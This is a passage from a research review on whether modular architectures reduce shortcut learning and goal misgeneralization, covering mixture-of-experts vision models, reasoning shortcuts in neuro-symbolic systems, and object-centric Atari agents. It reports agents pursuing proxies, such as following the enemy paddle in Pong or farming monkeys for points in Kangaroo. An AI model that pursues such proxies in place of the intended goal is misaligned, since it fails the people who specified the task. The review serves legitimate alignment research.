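The network with experts beat the ordinary transformer on all eight datasets, by an average of 2.2 points. The largest gain was 6.5 points on TerraIncognita, where networks can easily rely on the background. But the ordinary transformer had done unusually badly on that dataset, and the network with experts beat ResNet-50 there by only 1.3 points. On DomainNet, changing from ResNet-50 to a transformer helped far more than adding experts did.

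Some of the benefit may have come from the extra parameters, since each expert is as complex as an ordinary block. The gain was also much smaller, about 0.5 points of accuracy on average, when Li and colleagues trained on paintings alone and tested on five other styles. Like invariant risk minimization, the experts may be most useful when training already covers several environments.

Invariant risk minimization's success on Colored MNIST did not carry over to these images. With ResNet-50, it did worse than ordinary training on three of the first five datasets and only slightly better on the other two.

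Li and colleagues also offer a theory of when an architecture helps. They suppose that both an intended rule and a misleading one fit the training data perfectly, and they measure how well a network with n modules matches a rule by

n × max M

where M is the number of examples a module needs to learn its part of the rule, and the maximum is over all the modules. A lower value means a better match. Under their assumptions, the network generalizes correctly if this value for the intended rule is no larger than the training set, and fails if the same is true for the misleading rule. A modular design can therefore help or harm, depending on which rule its divisions match. The two-path calculation gave a similar result, in that separation strengthened whichever cue the network learned faster.

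According to the theory, experts are well suited to recognizing objects because an object has several distinguishing parts. Grey skin may be enough to identify an elephant in photographs, but a drawing may show only the ears, tusks and trunk. In a test with pictures of birds, the router tended to send different body parts to different experts, and two experts received mostly background. The network can still use the background, however, because later layers receive the output of every expert.

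### Making modules learn different features

If several modules can all use the same proxy, they may all learn it. Yunis (2026) studied this in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, using images with two halves. One class pairs a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other pairs a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half identifies the class perfectly, so the set-up resembles CoinRun more than Colored MNIST does. Earlier researchers found that ordinary networks used only the digit, and that combining several independently trained networks did not help.

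Yunis trained a series of networks on the same images and prevented each new one from using the directions in its weights that had mattered most to its predecessors. The first network relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the digits made almost all its answers wrong. Later networks relied on the photograph, and swapping the photographs gave them error rates above 60%. Forcing networks to differ therefore uncovered a feature that separation alone had not, but the later networks also made more mistakes on normal test images.

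Results were mixed on larger problems. When Yunis reused image classifiers' features for a new set of images, the same method reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for a group of independently trained classifiers. Penalizing similar internal representations raised accuracy to 35.7%. In language models, neither that penalty nor several methods that encouraged the models to give different predictions led to any improvement.

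In *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) encourage differences between experts within one network and also change how it combines their answers. They work on language tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where a common shortcut is to answer yes if the sentences share many words. Their network has one shared encoder, which turns the text into numbers, and several experts that each predict an answer.

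During training, a penalty discourages the router from treating all inputs alike. For two examples, it multiplies their weights for each expert and adds the products. With two experts, weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 0.18. Because there are usually more examples than experts, the penalty leaves out a set number of the most similar examples, so that some can share an expert.

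In the test, the network combines the experts' predictions pessimistically because nobody knows which features have become unreliable. For example, it could score each answer by the lowest probability any expert gives it.

| Possible answer | Expert relying on shared words | Other expert | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.315 | 0.08 |
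| Contradicts | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

In this invented example, averaging gives "follows" because one expert is very confident, while the cautious rule gives "undecided". Honda and colleagues report that their method made the network significantly more robust when shortcuts stopped working. Nobody has to identify the shortcuts to use the method, and developers can tune it without data from the new conditions.

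But the penalty only pushes experts to receive different inputs, not to learn different features. If two cues agree in every training example, experts can receive different examples and still all learn the same cue. A rule that makes the agent cautious when experts disagree would then have no effect. Even if one expert had learned the coin cue and another the wall cue, caution could at most keep the agent from committing to the wall.

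### Does each expert see too little data?

Dividing a network into experts could also increase its reliance on misleading features. Yunis argues that each expert sees less data than the whole network and is therefore more likely to pick up spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but not in general. The thesis does not measure this effect.

The argument is sound for small amounts of data. Suppose a network has 800 training examples, each with a 1% chance of contradicting a proxy. The chance that none of them contradicts it is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. If the router divides the examples randomly and equally among eight experts, each gets 100, and the chance that a given expert gets no contradicting example is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 examples per expert, that chance is practically zero. If the proxy is perfect in training, as the wall was in CoinRun, an expert gets no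 counterexamples however much data it has.

Actual routers don't divide examples randomly, which could matter more than the amount of data. Even in a very large dataset, a router might send all the counterexamples to one expert, leaving the other seven with only examples in which the misleading feature perfectly predicts the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for one simple type of task, that the misleading feature dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The division might still be harmless if the router later sent cases like the counterexamples to the expert that had learned from them, but it may not do so in unfamiliar conditions.

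The experiments are only indirect tests. Each expert in Li and colleagues' network processed only some of the image patches, yet the network did better than the ordinary transformer on every dataset. This is evidence against a large general disadvantage from giving each expert less data, but much of the network was shared and learned from all the data. D'Amario and colleagues' results suggest that the variety of combinations matters more than the number of examples, since ten times as many examples of the same combinations didn't help their most finely divided networks.

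*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) varied the amount of data directly, though in monolithic networks. In one variant of Colored MNIST, cutting the training set from 60,000 examples to 1,000 raised the test error of ordinary training from 72% to 78%. In another, the error fell from 68% to 65%. The error of invariant risk minimization rose much more, from 33% to 77% in the first variant and from 45% to 66% in the second. Less data therefore did little harm to a network that already relied on colour, but it removed most of the benefit of a method that could have corrected that reliance.

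No one appears to have measured the effect in a mixture of experts. A direct test would keep the architecture fixed, vary the number and variety of examples each expert receives, and then reverse the proxy.

### Where shortcuts sit in ordinary networks

Modularity would be especially useful if a shortcut occupied one part of a network, because developers could then retrain or remove that part. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a part in four types of image classifier, each divided into six consecutive blocks of layers. In one of the three datasets, a small digit in the corner of each picture revealed the answer. Another had misleading backgrounds behind birds, and the third had a misleading link between hair colour and gender.

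The researchers trained some blocks on these skewed images and others on clean images, in which the proxy was useless. Suppose a network trained entirely on clean data has a 10% error rate on clean test images, and one trained entirely on skewed data has a 40% error rate. If early blocks trained on skewed data, followed by later blocks trained on clean data, have a 25% error rate, the early blocks account for 15 of the 30 extra percentage points, because they have lost information about the intended feature that the later blocks can't recover. The reverse combination shows how much the early blocks make the proxy easier to use.

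No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. The early layers mostly encoded the proxy, while the deeper layers mostly lost the intended feature. The blocks also interacted, so their separate contributions generally did not add up to the total effect. The shortcut's distribution across blocks varied so much between datasets and architectures that Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend designing remedies for each case.

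This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' discovery of better subnetworks, because a subnetwork can run through every layer. But it is a problem for designs that add experts only near the end. All the experts in Honda and colleagues' network depend on one shared encoder, so if that encoder discards the intended feature, none of them can recover it.

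## Can a system with separate perception and reasoning give right answers for wrong reasons?

In a neuro-symbolic system, the designer specifies what the perception module passes to the reasoning module, whereas nobody specified what the shared encoder in Honda and colleagues' network should pass to the experts. The perception module is a neural network that turns an image into a list of named concepts, and the reasoning module computes the answer from those concepts using rules the designer wrote. In a self-driving car, for example, the perception module might detect whether the camera shows a green light, a red light or a pedestrian, and the rule might be to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. This bottleneck of named concepts is one of the strictest forms of enforced modularity.

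Designers usually train perception on the final answers alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The names of the concepts then have no effect on training. If a self-driving car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, a perception module that reports pedestrians as red lights still gets a perfect score, because the car stops whenever it should. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call it a reasoning shortcut when perception assigns the wrong concepts but the rules still derive the right answer to every training example. The error matters if someone reuses the module in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on with people in the road.

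### Two images and a swap

A smaller example is simple enough to check every case. A system sees two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and must determine whether the digits differ. The same perception network reads each image separately, and the reasoning module compares the two readings. Suppose the network has learned to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| Images | Swapped reading | Do they differ? | Answer from swapped reading | Are both 1? | Answer from swapped reading |
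|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No | No | Yes | No (wrong) |

The swapped reading gives the right answer to the training question on all four inputs, so more training images can't reveal the error. If a developer reuses the same perception for the question "are both 1?", the system is right on only two of the four. Here the problem appears on the same images as in training when only the rule changes, whereas in CoinRun the experimenters had to move the coin to reveal it.

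Training on both questions leaves only the correct reading. A network that reads one image at a time can read the digits correctly, swap 0 and 1, always report 0, or always report 1. Asking whether the digits differ rules out the two constant readings but not the swap. Asking whether both are 1 rules out all three wrong readings by itself, so the designer's choice of tasks matters more than the number of tasks.

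All this assumes that perception reads the images separately. A network that reads them together can report any pair of digits for any pair of images. When the only question is whether the digits differ, Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts for such a network, compared with 1 for a network that reads each image separately. Adding the question "are both 1?" reduces the 15 to 3. The network must then recognize (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it can still confuse (0, 1) with (1, 0).

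### Counting the wrong assignments

The general theory comes from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that perception reports, and β(g) the answer that the rules derive from g. Perception earns a perfect training score if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training

The intended perception, α(g) = g, meets this condition. Every other α that meets it is a shortcut. The theory's term for these shortcuts is "unintended optima." They score as well on the training objective as the intended solution, so training longer or more accurately does not remove them.

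The count depends on four conditions:

- the rules, which may derive the same answer from many combinations of concepts
- the training data, which may leave some combinations out
- the training objective, which may or may not reward anything besides correct answers
- the architecture, which limits the α that perception can learn

When only the rules constrain perception, many different perception modules can produce the right answers. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer and all of them occur in training, an unrestricted perception module can map them to one another in M^M ways. The three driving concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) have eight combinations. Only a green light with no red light and no pedestrian means "go", and the other seven mean "stop". This gives 1¹ × 7⁷ = 823,543 perception modules that always choose the right action, only one of which is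 intended.

Gaps in the training data can create shortcuts even when the rules are demanding. Suppose a system learns to add handwritten digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can misread 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because 5 must be half of 10 and the other digits follow from it. The added examples work like disambiguating examples in CoinRun.

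The theory assumes that an image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It also counts only perception modules that assign a single set of concepts to each image, although mixtures of shortcuts can be optimal too. But for reasoning modules based on probabilistic logic, a count of zero shortcuts guarantees that any system that fits the training distribution perfectly has learned the intended concepts.

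### Symmetries in the rules

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) trace shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways of rearranging the concepts without breaking the rules. In their main example, four outputs a, b, c and d should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each output has a different digit, and the rules require that a + d = 3 and b + c = 3. Swapping a with d, swapping b with c, and exchanging the two pairs all keep to the rules. Each change can be made or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments, 7 of which are shortcuts. Telling the system that b is 1 also fixes c and leaves two assignments. Then telling it that a is 0 leaves only the intended one.

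Testing for shortcuts by swapping two concepts at a time can miss some. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each is one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the incorrect assignments 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy every rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method does either quickly in all cases.

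The check can still be fast in practice. It took about half a second or less on eight benchmarks, although the search stopped once it had found 10,000 solutions. It reached that limit on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts. The repair method that worked there added constraints that each tied one output to its intended meaning. It needed 21 of them, one for every output, because the rules alone did not determine the meaning of any output. The analysis used only a few artificial examples for this dataset, so the full training data may allow fewer shortcuts.

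### Which concepts do trained systems learn?

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues measured how often it does in three kinds of neuro-symbolic system. They used two tasks with complete training data, which were deciding whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s and adding two handwritten digits. For each kind of system, they examined 30 runs that had learned to answer almost perfectly. All the runs on the bit task and between 83% and 100% of those on the digit task had learned a shortcut. When they made perception process each bit or digit separately, no runs learned a shortcut.

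This is some of the clearest evidence that enforced separation can help, because the rules and the training data stayed the same. The result for the bits also depends on using three of them. If a single reader swaps 0 and 1 in all three bits, it changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so every answer is wrong. With two bits, as in the two-image example, the swap would have gone unnoticed.

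Separate processing did not stop systems from getting the sums right while misidentifying the digits when the training data had gaps. In a version of the addition task called MNIST-EvenOdd, training covers only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and both digits in each pair are even or both are odd. The researchers scored the systems by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most instances of a category and raises few false alarms. The three systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits.

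They also tested one kind of system, DeepProbLog, on BDD-OIA, where it had to choose among driving actions such as stopping or turning left.

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions, with a penalty that favours varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Correct actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

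Concept labels improved the concepts by 21 points and made the actions about 3 points worse. A developer who compared these systems only by their actions would choose one with poor concepts. The conflict between better concepts and better actions may come partly from the labels, since many of those relevant to turning left were wrong.

### What the remedies cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a few may do little. On MNIST-EvenOdd, labelling some of the digits raised the F1 for digits to 21.5 in one system and left it below 1 in the other two. Adding the penalty for varied concepts raised the three systems' scores to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6. In the worst case, a designer has to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misread the rest.

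Training on several tasks requires answers for each task but no concept labels. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, Marconato and colleagues found that systems trained only on sums scored about 0 on recognizing the digits, and those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78. Systems trained on both scored at least 98. But the added task helps only if the shortcut gives wrong answers on it, just as reusing a module across tasks helps only if the tasks differ in the right way. For example, a system trained on the earlier sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, could also be trained to say whether the first digit is larger. If it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, it still gets both sums and both comparisons right.

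Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to get more out of a few labels by using prototypes. Their network turns each image into a point in space, and the prototype of a concept is the average position of its labelled examples. The probability that a new image shows concept c is proportional to

exp(−d²)

where d is the distance between the image and the prototype of c. For instance, an image with a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "4" and 3 from the one for "9" is about 88% likely to be a 4 if those are the only options. Labelled examples thus continue to influence how the network reads unlabelled images while it learns from the sums.

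With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 for digits on MNIST-EvenOdd from 4 to 96. Pretraining the ordinary network on the same images and more than 150 altered copies gave an F1 of only 55. The gain therefore came mostly from how the network used the labels.

Prototypes helped much less on the driving task. On BDD-OIA, 126 labelled images raised the F1 for concepts from 8 to 16, and the reported spread was about as large as the scores. The baseline is far below the 39.4 in the earlier experiment, so the scores from the two experiments are not comparable. The method assumes that images of the same concept lie close together, which is more plausible for a handwritten 4 than for an obstacle on a road. It also needs labelled examples of each concept. On a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's F1 for concepts fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labelled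 example, and to 42 when two had none.

Some remedies use no additional labels. For example, a designer can require the system to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which prevents it from reading two different digits as the same one. The system can still swap digits, because a network that reads every 0 as a 1 can learn to draw a 0 from the concept "1".

If a shortcut is impractical to remove, the system can at least report low confidence in the affected concepts. BEARS, a method from Marconato and colleagues, trains an ensemble of perception modules to solve the task in different ways. One module might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, while all of them agree about green lights. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence only for the concepts that the training data leaves ambiguous, so people can label those first. Five to ten modules are enough,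 but the developer has to train them all, and the shortcuts remain until someone supplies the labels.

A single perception module often can't express this uncertainty, because most of these systems treat the concepts as independent once they have seen the image. Suppose the two images show 1 and 0. Swapping the digits doesn't change the answer to the training question, so a well-calibrated system would give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a 50% chance each. But if perception independently gives each image a 50% chance of being a 1, it also gives "0, 0" and "1, 1" a 25% chance each. The reasoning module then assigns only a 50% chance to the correct answer, that the images differ. Training penalizes this, so the perception module becomes confident in one reading. Separating perception from reasoning therefore removes 14 of the 15 shortcuts but makes the remaining one harder to notice.

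Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by averaging one trained network's outputs over the symmetries of the rules, which are all the rearrangements of concepts that leave the answers unchanged. In the two-image example, averaging the network's output with the swapped version gives exactly 50% each for "1, 0" and "0, 1". On tasks with handwritten digits, the resulting confidence was better calibrated than an ensemble's, and the answers stayed just as accurate. The method is exact only if the symmetries hold in the data as well as in the rules.

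### From classifiers to agents

A fixed interface limits what one module can pass to another, but it doesn't determine what those signals mean. Suppose the designer of a CoinRun agent writes the goal "go to the coin" into the reasoning module and uses the reward only to train the perception module to report the coin's location. Since the coin is always against the wall at the end of the level in training, a perception module that reports the end of the level as "coin" earns the full reward. If the coin is somewhere else after training, the agent runs past it, and an engineer who inspects the written goal will find nothing wrong.

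The agent would behave exactly like one that had learned the wrong goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this could be goal misgeneralization or a capability failure, depending on how easily further training would correct it. In either case, protecting the goal module would not have prevented this behavior.

The argument from ambiguity applies to agents because it requires only that two meanings fit the training signal equally well. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which an agent had to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. An agent that mistakes each object for the other earns the same reward as one that recognizes both. The researchers found a very large number of shortcuts in tasks of this kind. These shortcuts did no harm on the original task, but such a swap can cause errors when developers reuse the concepts. For example, an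 agent later asked for only the gem could competently fetch the pickaxe, which is very close to goal misgeneralization.

Other assumptions carry over less well. The theory describes perfect performance on a fixed set of examples, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next, and its training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. An agent that happened to pick up the gem and saw the result might get information that a fixed set of images doesn't contain.

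The biggest difference between these systems and most agents is that these systems have a fixed, correct reasoning module. Most agents, including many game-playing agents with concept bottlenecks, learn how to act on their concepts. A system that learns both its concepts and its rules can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules that compensate for them, so there can be far more shortcuts. Concept labels are also less effective in such a system, because they can correct the concepts without correcting the rules.

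## Do agents that see objects and relations pursue the intended goal?

Game-playing agents with concept bottlenecks provide more direct evidence about goal misgeneralization than image classifiers do, because they act over many steps and must learn how to use their concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe reasoning shortcuts in such agents as relatively underexplored. Researchers know more about a simpler fault, in which the agent perceives objects well but bases its actions on the wrong one.

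The best-documented case comes from Pong, a video game in which two players each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) found that a modular agent that played Pong well largely ignored the ball.

### An agent built in stages

Their modular agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), choose an action in three stages:

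1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's type, size, colour and orientation, and its current and previous positions.
2. A relation extractor applies functions that the designers chose in advance, such as the distance between two objects along one axis or the speed of a single object. This stage learns nothing.
3. An action selector picks a move from the relations and, if the designers allow it, the object properties. It starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, which learns by reinforcement learning. The researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as "Is the flag more than 15 pixels away?" that ends in an action.

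The researchers read the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of training an object extractor. These positions are almost perfectly accurate, so an entry labelled "ball" does describe the ball, and any mistake in what the agent follows has to come from the action selector. The researchers also imitated a realistic detector by hiding 5% of objects and shifting positions by a few pixels. Neural-network versions of the agents still learned about as well on every game except Kangaroo.

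Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games for 20 million frames each, with three random seeds. For comparison, they trained ordinary deep agents, which use a single convolutional network to turn the screen image into an action. The SCoBots did about as well or better on all nine games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the SCoBots averaged 17.2 without human guidance, the deep agents averaged 16.4, and random play averaged −20.7.

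### Following the wrong paddle

When the researchers read the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot, they found that the agent moved its paddle according to its vertical distance from the enemy's paddle. The game's code makes the enemy follow the ball with a small delay, so the enemy's position is an excellent proxy for the ball's. The correlation between their vertical positions was 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play.

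A rough calculation shows how little an agent loses by using this proxy. The agent's paddle can move over a range of about 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over a similar range, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. The typical error from estimating the ball's height from the enemy's is then

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that centres it on the ball's estimated position will usually still hit the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the enemy's position may even be a more reliable guide than the ball's, because the ball flickers on the screen.

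The researchers then tested the trained agents on two modified versions of Pong, one in which the enemy was invisible but still played, and one in which it stopped moving after returning the ball. When the enemy was invisible, both the unguided SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play.

Modularity did not prevent the shortcut, even though the SCoBot's list of objects included the ball, correctly labelled, and its available relations included the distance between ball and paddle. The distance to the enemy was also available, and the reward barely favored using one distance over the other. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that describing a game in terms of objects does not break the correlations between them.

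The problem persists in Dillies and colleagues' own tool, which infers a game's rules by looking for simple equations that link the objects to the values in the game's memory. In Pong, it equated the enemy's speed with the ball's vertical speed, because that equation was simpler than the true rule, under which the enemy moves towards the ball. They suggest changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the enemy's rule changes with it. This would create examples that distinguish the two rules, which ordinary play lacks.

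### Is the Pong failure goal misgeneralization?

Delfosse and colleagues treat the Pong failure as the same kind of problem as the one in CoinRun. But an agent that lines up with the enemy's paddle might be trying to match the enemy, or it might be trying to hit the ball and locating the ball poorly. Dillies and colleagues describe the failure in the second way, saying that the agent uses the enemy's position to estimate the ball's.

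Hiding the enemy can't show whether an agent's goal or its capabilities misgeneralized. An agent with nothing to line up with plays badly in either case, and a fall to random play looks like capability misgeneralization. The version in which the enemy stops moving is more informative. If the agent kept its paddle level with the motionless enemy while the ball went past, it would be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers couldn't tell this from a low score alone, so they would have to record where the paddle went.

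Even that result would be hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues diagnose goal misgeneralization when a goal explains an agent's path better than a simple rule mapping perception to action. In Pong, the goal "match the enemy" and the rule "move down if the enemy is lower" predict the same moves. The Pong failure is therefore closer to shortcut learning and is weaker evidence about goals than the CoinRun failure, where the agent's capabilities are easier to distinguish from its goal.

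### Finding the fault and correcting it

The modular design did make the shortcut visible. For the deep agents, the researchers had only importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence a decision. These maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play. The SCoBot's tree showed which distance determined the move, which led the researchers to examine the enemy's behavior and then design the modified games.

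The researchers also corrected the shortcut easily, by deleting the enemy from the list of objects and training the agent without it. The resulting SCoBots averaged 17.5 on ordinary Pong and could still play when the enemy was invisible. Agents with and without access to the enemy scored almost the same in training conditions, which confirms that the reward did little to discourage the shortcut.

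However, the corrected agents were newly trained, so their success doesn't show that the original agent had an intact skill that only needed redirecting. The correction worked because an agent can win Pong without seeing the enemy, by hitting the ball at steep angles that make it hard for the enemy to reach. In other games, the proxy may carry information that the agent needs. A CoinRun agent that could not perceive walls would be unable to head for the end of the level, but it might also fail to jump over walls.

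As a second remedy, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way did not rely on the enemy. Such rewards are easy to write when the agent's concepts have names, but they are easy to get wrong. In a skiing game, the researchers rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

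A second case shows that a readable agent doesn't have to be modular. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains a single decision tree by reinforcement learning. It tests the method on DistShift, a small grid where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent saw only a 3-by-3 area of the grid.

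The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree contained no general rule for reaching the goal. It had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounted to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural-network agents failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted the failure by reading their weights. When the researchers retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, it learned to recognize the goal and walk into it.

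The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck counts as a capability failure by the standard Langosco and colleagues used in CoinRun. The case is better evidence that people can detect a bad rule before it causes trouble. Marton (2026) explains in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that each question in this kind of tree concerns a single feature, so a reader can follow every step from input to output.

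Reading a tree is reliable only if the tree is the agent that will act. Many researchers, including Delfosse and colleagues, train a neural network and then convert it into a tree. In the SYMPOL experiments, trees converted from ordinary networks performed 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations worse than the networks themselves. SYMPOL's own trees had practically no gap because they weren't converted from networks. A converted tree may therefore be a poor guide to the network it came from.

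### Simplified games as a test

The Pong result led to broader tests with HackAtari, a tool for modifying Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) focuses on changes that make a game simpler, because people do as well or better on the simplified versions. If an agent does worse, added difficulty can't be the reason.

The study tested several kinds of object-based agent and an ordinary convolutional network on the same 15 game variations. The object-based agents coped well with changes in appearance, such as new colours, but still failed on most changes to the gameplay. A new colour hardly alters a list of positions, but changing how the objects behave can break a correlation that the agent relies on.

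In Pong, for example, Dillies and colleagues note that agents do worse if the enemy stops moving while the ball is heading towards the player. The enemy remains visible, so the drop can't be due to a missing object.

Newer agents complicate the picture. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that receive each object's position on the screen with agents that receive its position relative to the player. The conversion is a subtraction:

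relative position = object's position − player's position

They trained each kind of agent on 13 games for 40 million frames with five seeds, using both a simple network and a transformer. They then tested the agents without further training. In one test, they hid the enemy in Pong. In another, they stopped all the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a busy road.

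| Agent | Pong | Pong, enemy hidden | Freeway | Freeway, cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, convolutional network | 17 | 17 | 32 | 32 |
| Screen positions, simple network | 18 | −19 | 31 | 0 |
| Screen positions, transformer | 18 | −20 | 31 | 8 |
| Relative positions, simple network | 18 | 18 | 32 | 32 |
| Relative positions, transformer | 13 | 14 | 32 | 32 |

The agents that received screen positions did far worse than the agent that saw only pixels. Some couldn't cross a road full of stationary cars. Across ten modified games, the agents with screen positions lost 30% and 62% of their performance, while the pixel agent lost 7% and the two agents with relative positions lost 4% and 7%. Separating perception from action therefore made the agents more fragile in these tests, unless the designers also chose a suitable way to describe the positions.

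It isn't clear why relative positions helped in Pong, since the enemy's relative position is just as good a proxy as its position on the screen. The unguided SCoBots also had access to distances between objects, and they still followed the enemy. It is also unclear why the pixel agents kept playing well when the 2024 pixel agents had dropped to random play. Derstroff and colleagues trained for twice as many frames, and the implementations differed. Still, a monolithic network doesn't always learn the shortcut, and a few training runs are a weak basis for ranking designs.

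Relative positions have a clearer advantage when the whole picture moves. If every object shifts by the same amount b, the subtraction cancels it:

(object + b) − (player + b) = object − player

When the game was shifted within the frame, the pixel agent lost 88% of its performance, the agents with screen positions lost 44% and 50%, and those with relative positions lost at most 5%. This improvement in capability would help an agent pursue any goal.

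The designer also has to choose the right reference point. In a game where the agent had to catch a moving target, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were relative to the player and 20.7 when they were relative to the target. With an irrelevant moving object as the reference point, it made 0.7. As with the hand-made layouts of neural module networks, much of the benefit comes from the designer's knowledge of the task.

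### When the reward is at fault

Some failures in this literature come from reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from some monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that both deep agents and unguided SCoBots tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which also earns points.

SCoBots given an additional reward for progress towards the joey completed the level. They also scored 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for the unguided SCoBots. The unguided agents' reward favoured the wrong behaviour, but their lower score suggests they may also have settled early for an easy source of points. The new reward corrected the problem, and the modular design helped mainly by making that reward easy to write.

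*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further with an agent called NEXUS. It has a separate neural network for each skill, such as moving up or collecting fruit, and a higher-level policy that chooses which skill to use. A language model helps write a reward for each skill, based partly on the game's manual. In some versions, the language model also writes rules for choosing between skills.

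In Kangaroo, NEXUS agents reliably learned to move up and collect fruit, while the other agents mostly fought threats. In Seaquest, a submarine game, NEXUS learned a more even range of skills, while the other agents mostly shot enemies. Emunds and colleagues also report that NEXUS was more robust when they simplified the games.

One agent in the comparison also had separate skill networks and a higher-level policy, but no separate rewards. It was among the agents that neglected the other skills, so dividing the network was probably not enough by itself. The additional rewards specified what each part should learn, much as concept labels do for a perception module. *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) also uses human knowledge to reduce misalignment, by teaching agents with explicit rules before they learn more freely.

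### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of modularity on goal misgeneralization. SCoBots have separate stages, but they also differ from deep agents in their inputs, the relations their designers supplied and their use of decision trees. No published study appears to have trained modular and monolithic agents on a CoinRun-type task while varying only the modularity.

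Some studies compare the two kinds of agent on other measures. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a network on tasks such as navigating near a predator. The network had specialized modules and a learned mechanism for choosing between them, and it earned more reward on average than centralized networks, including one with a similar kind of memory. But task reward doesn't show what either kind of agent would pursue if a proxy and the intended goal called for different actions.

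A direct test would give both designs the same inputs, training levels and number of parameters. It would then move the coin and count separately how often each agent died, got stuck, or reached the end of the level without the coin. The last figure matters most, because a modular agent that simply survived longer would collect more coins by accident.

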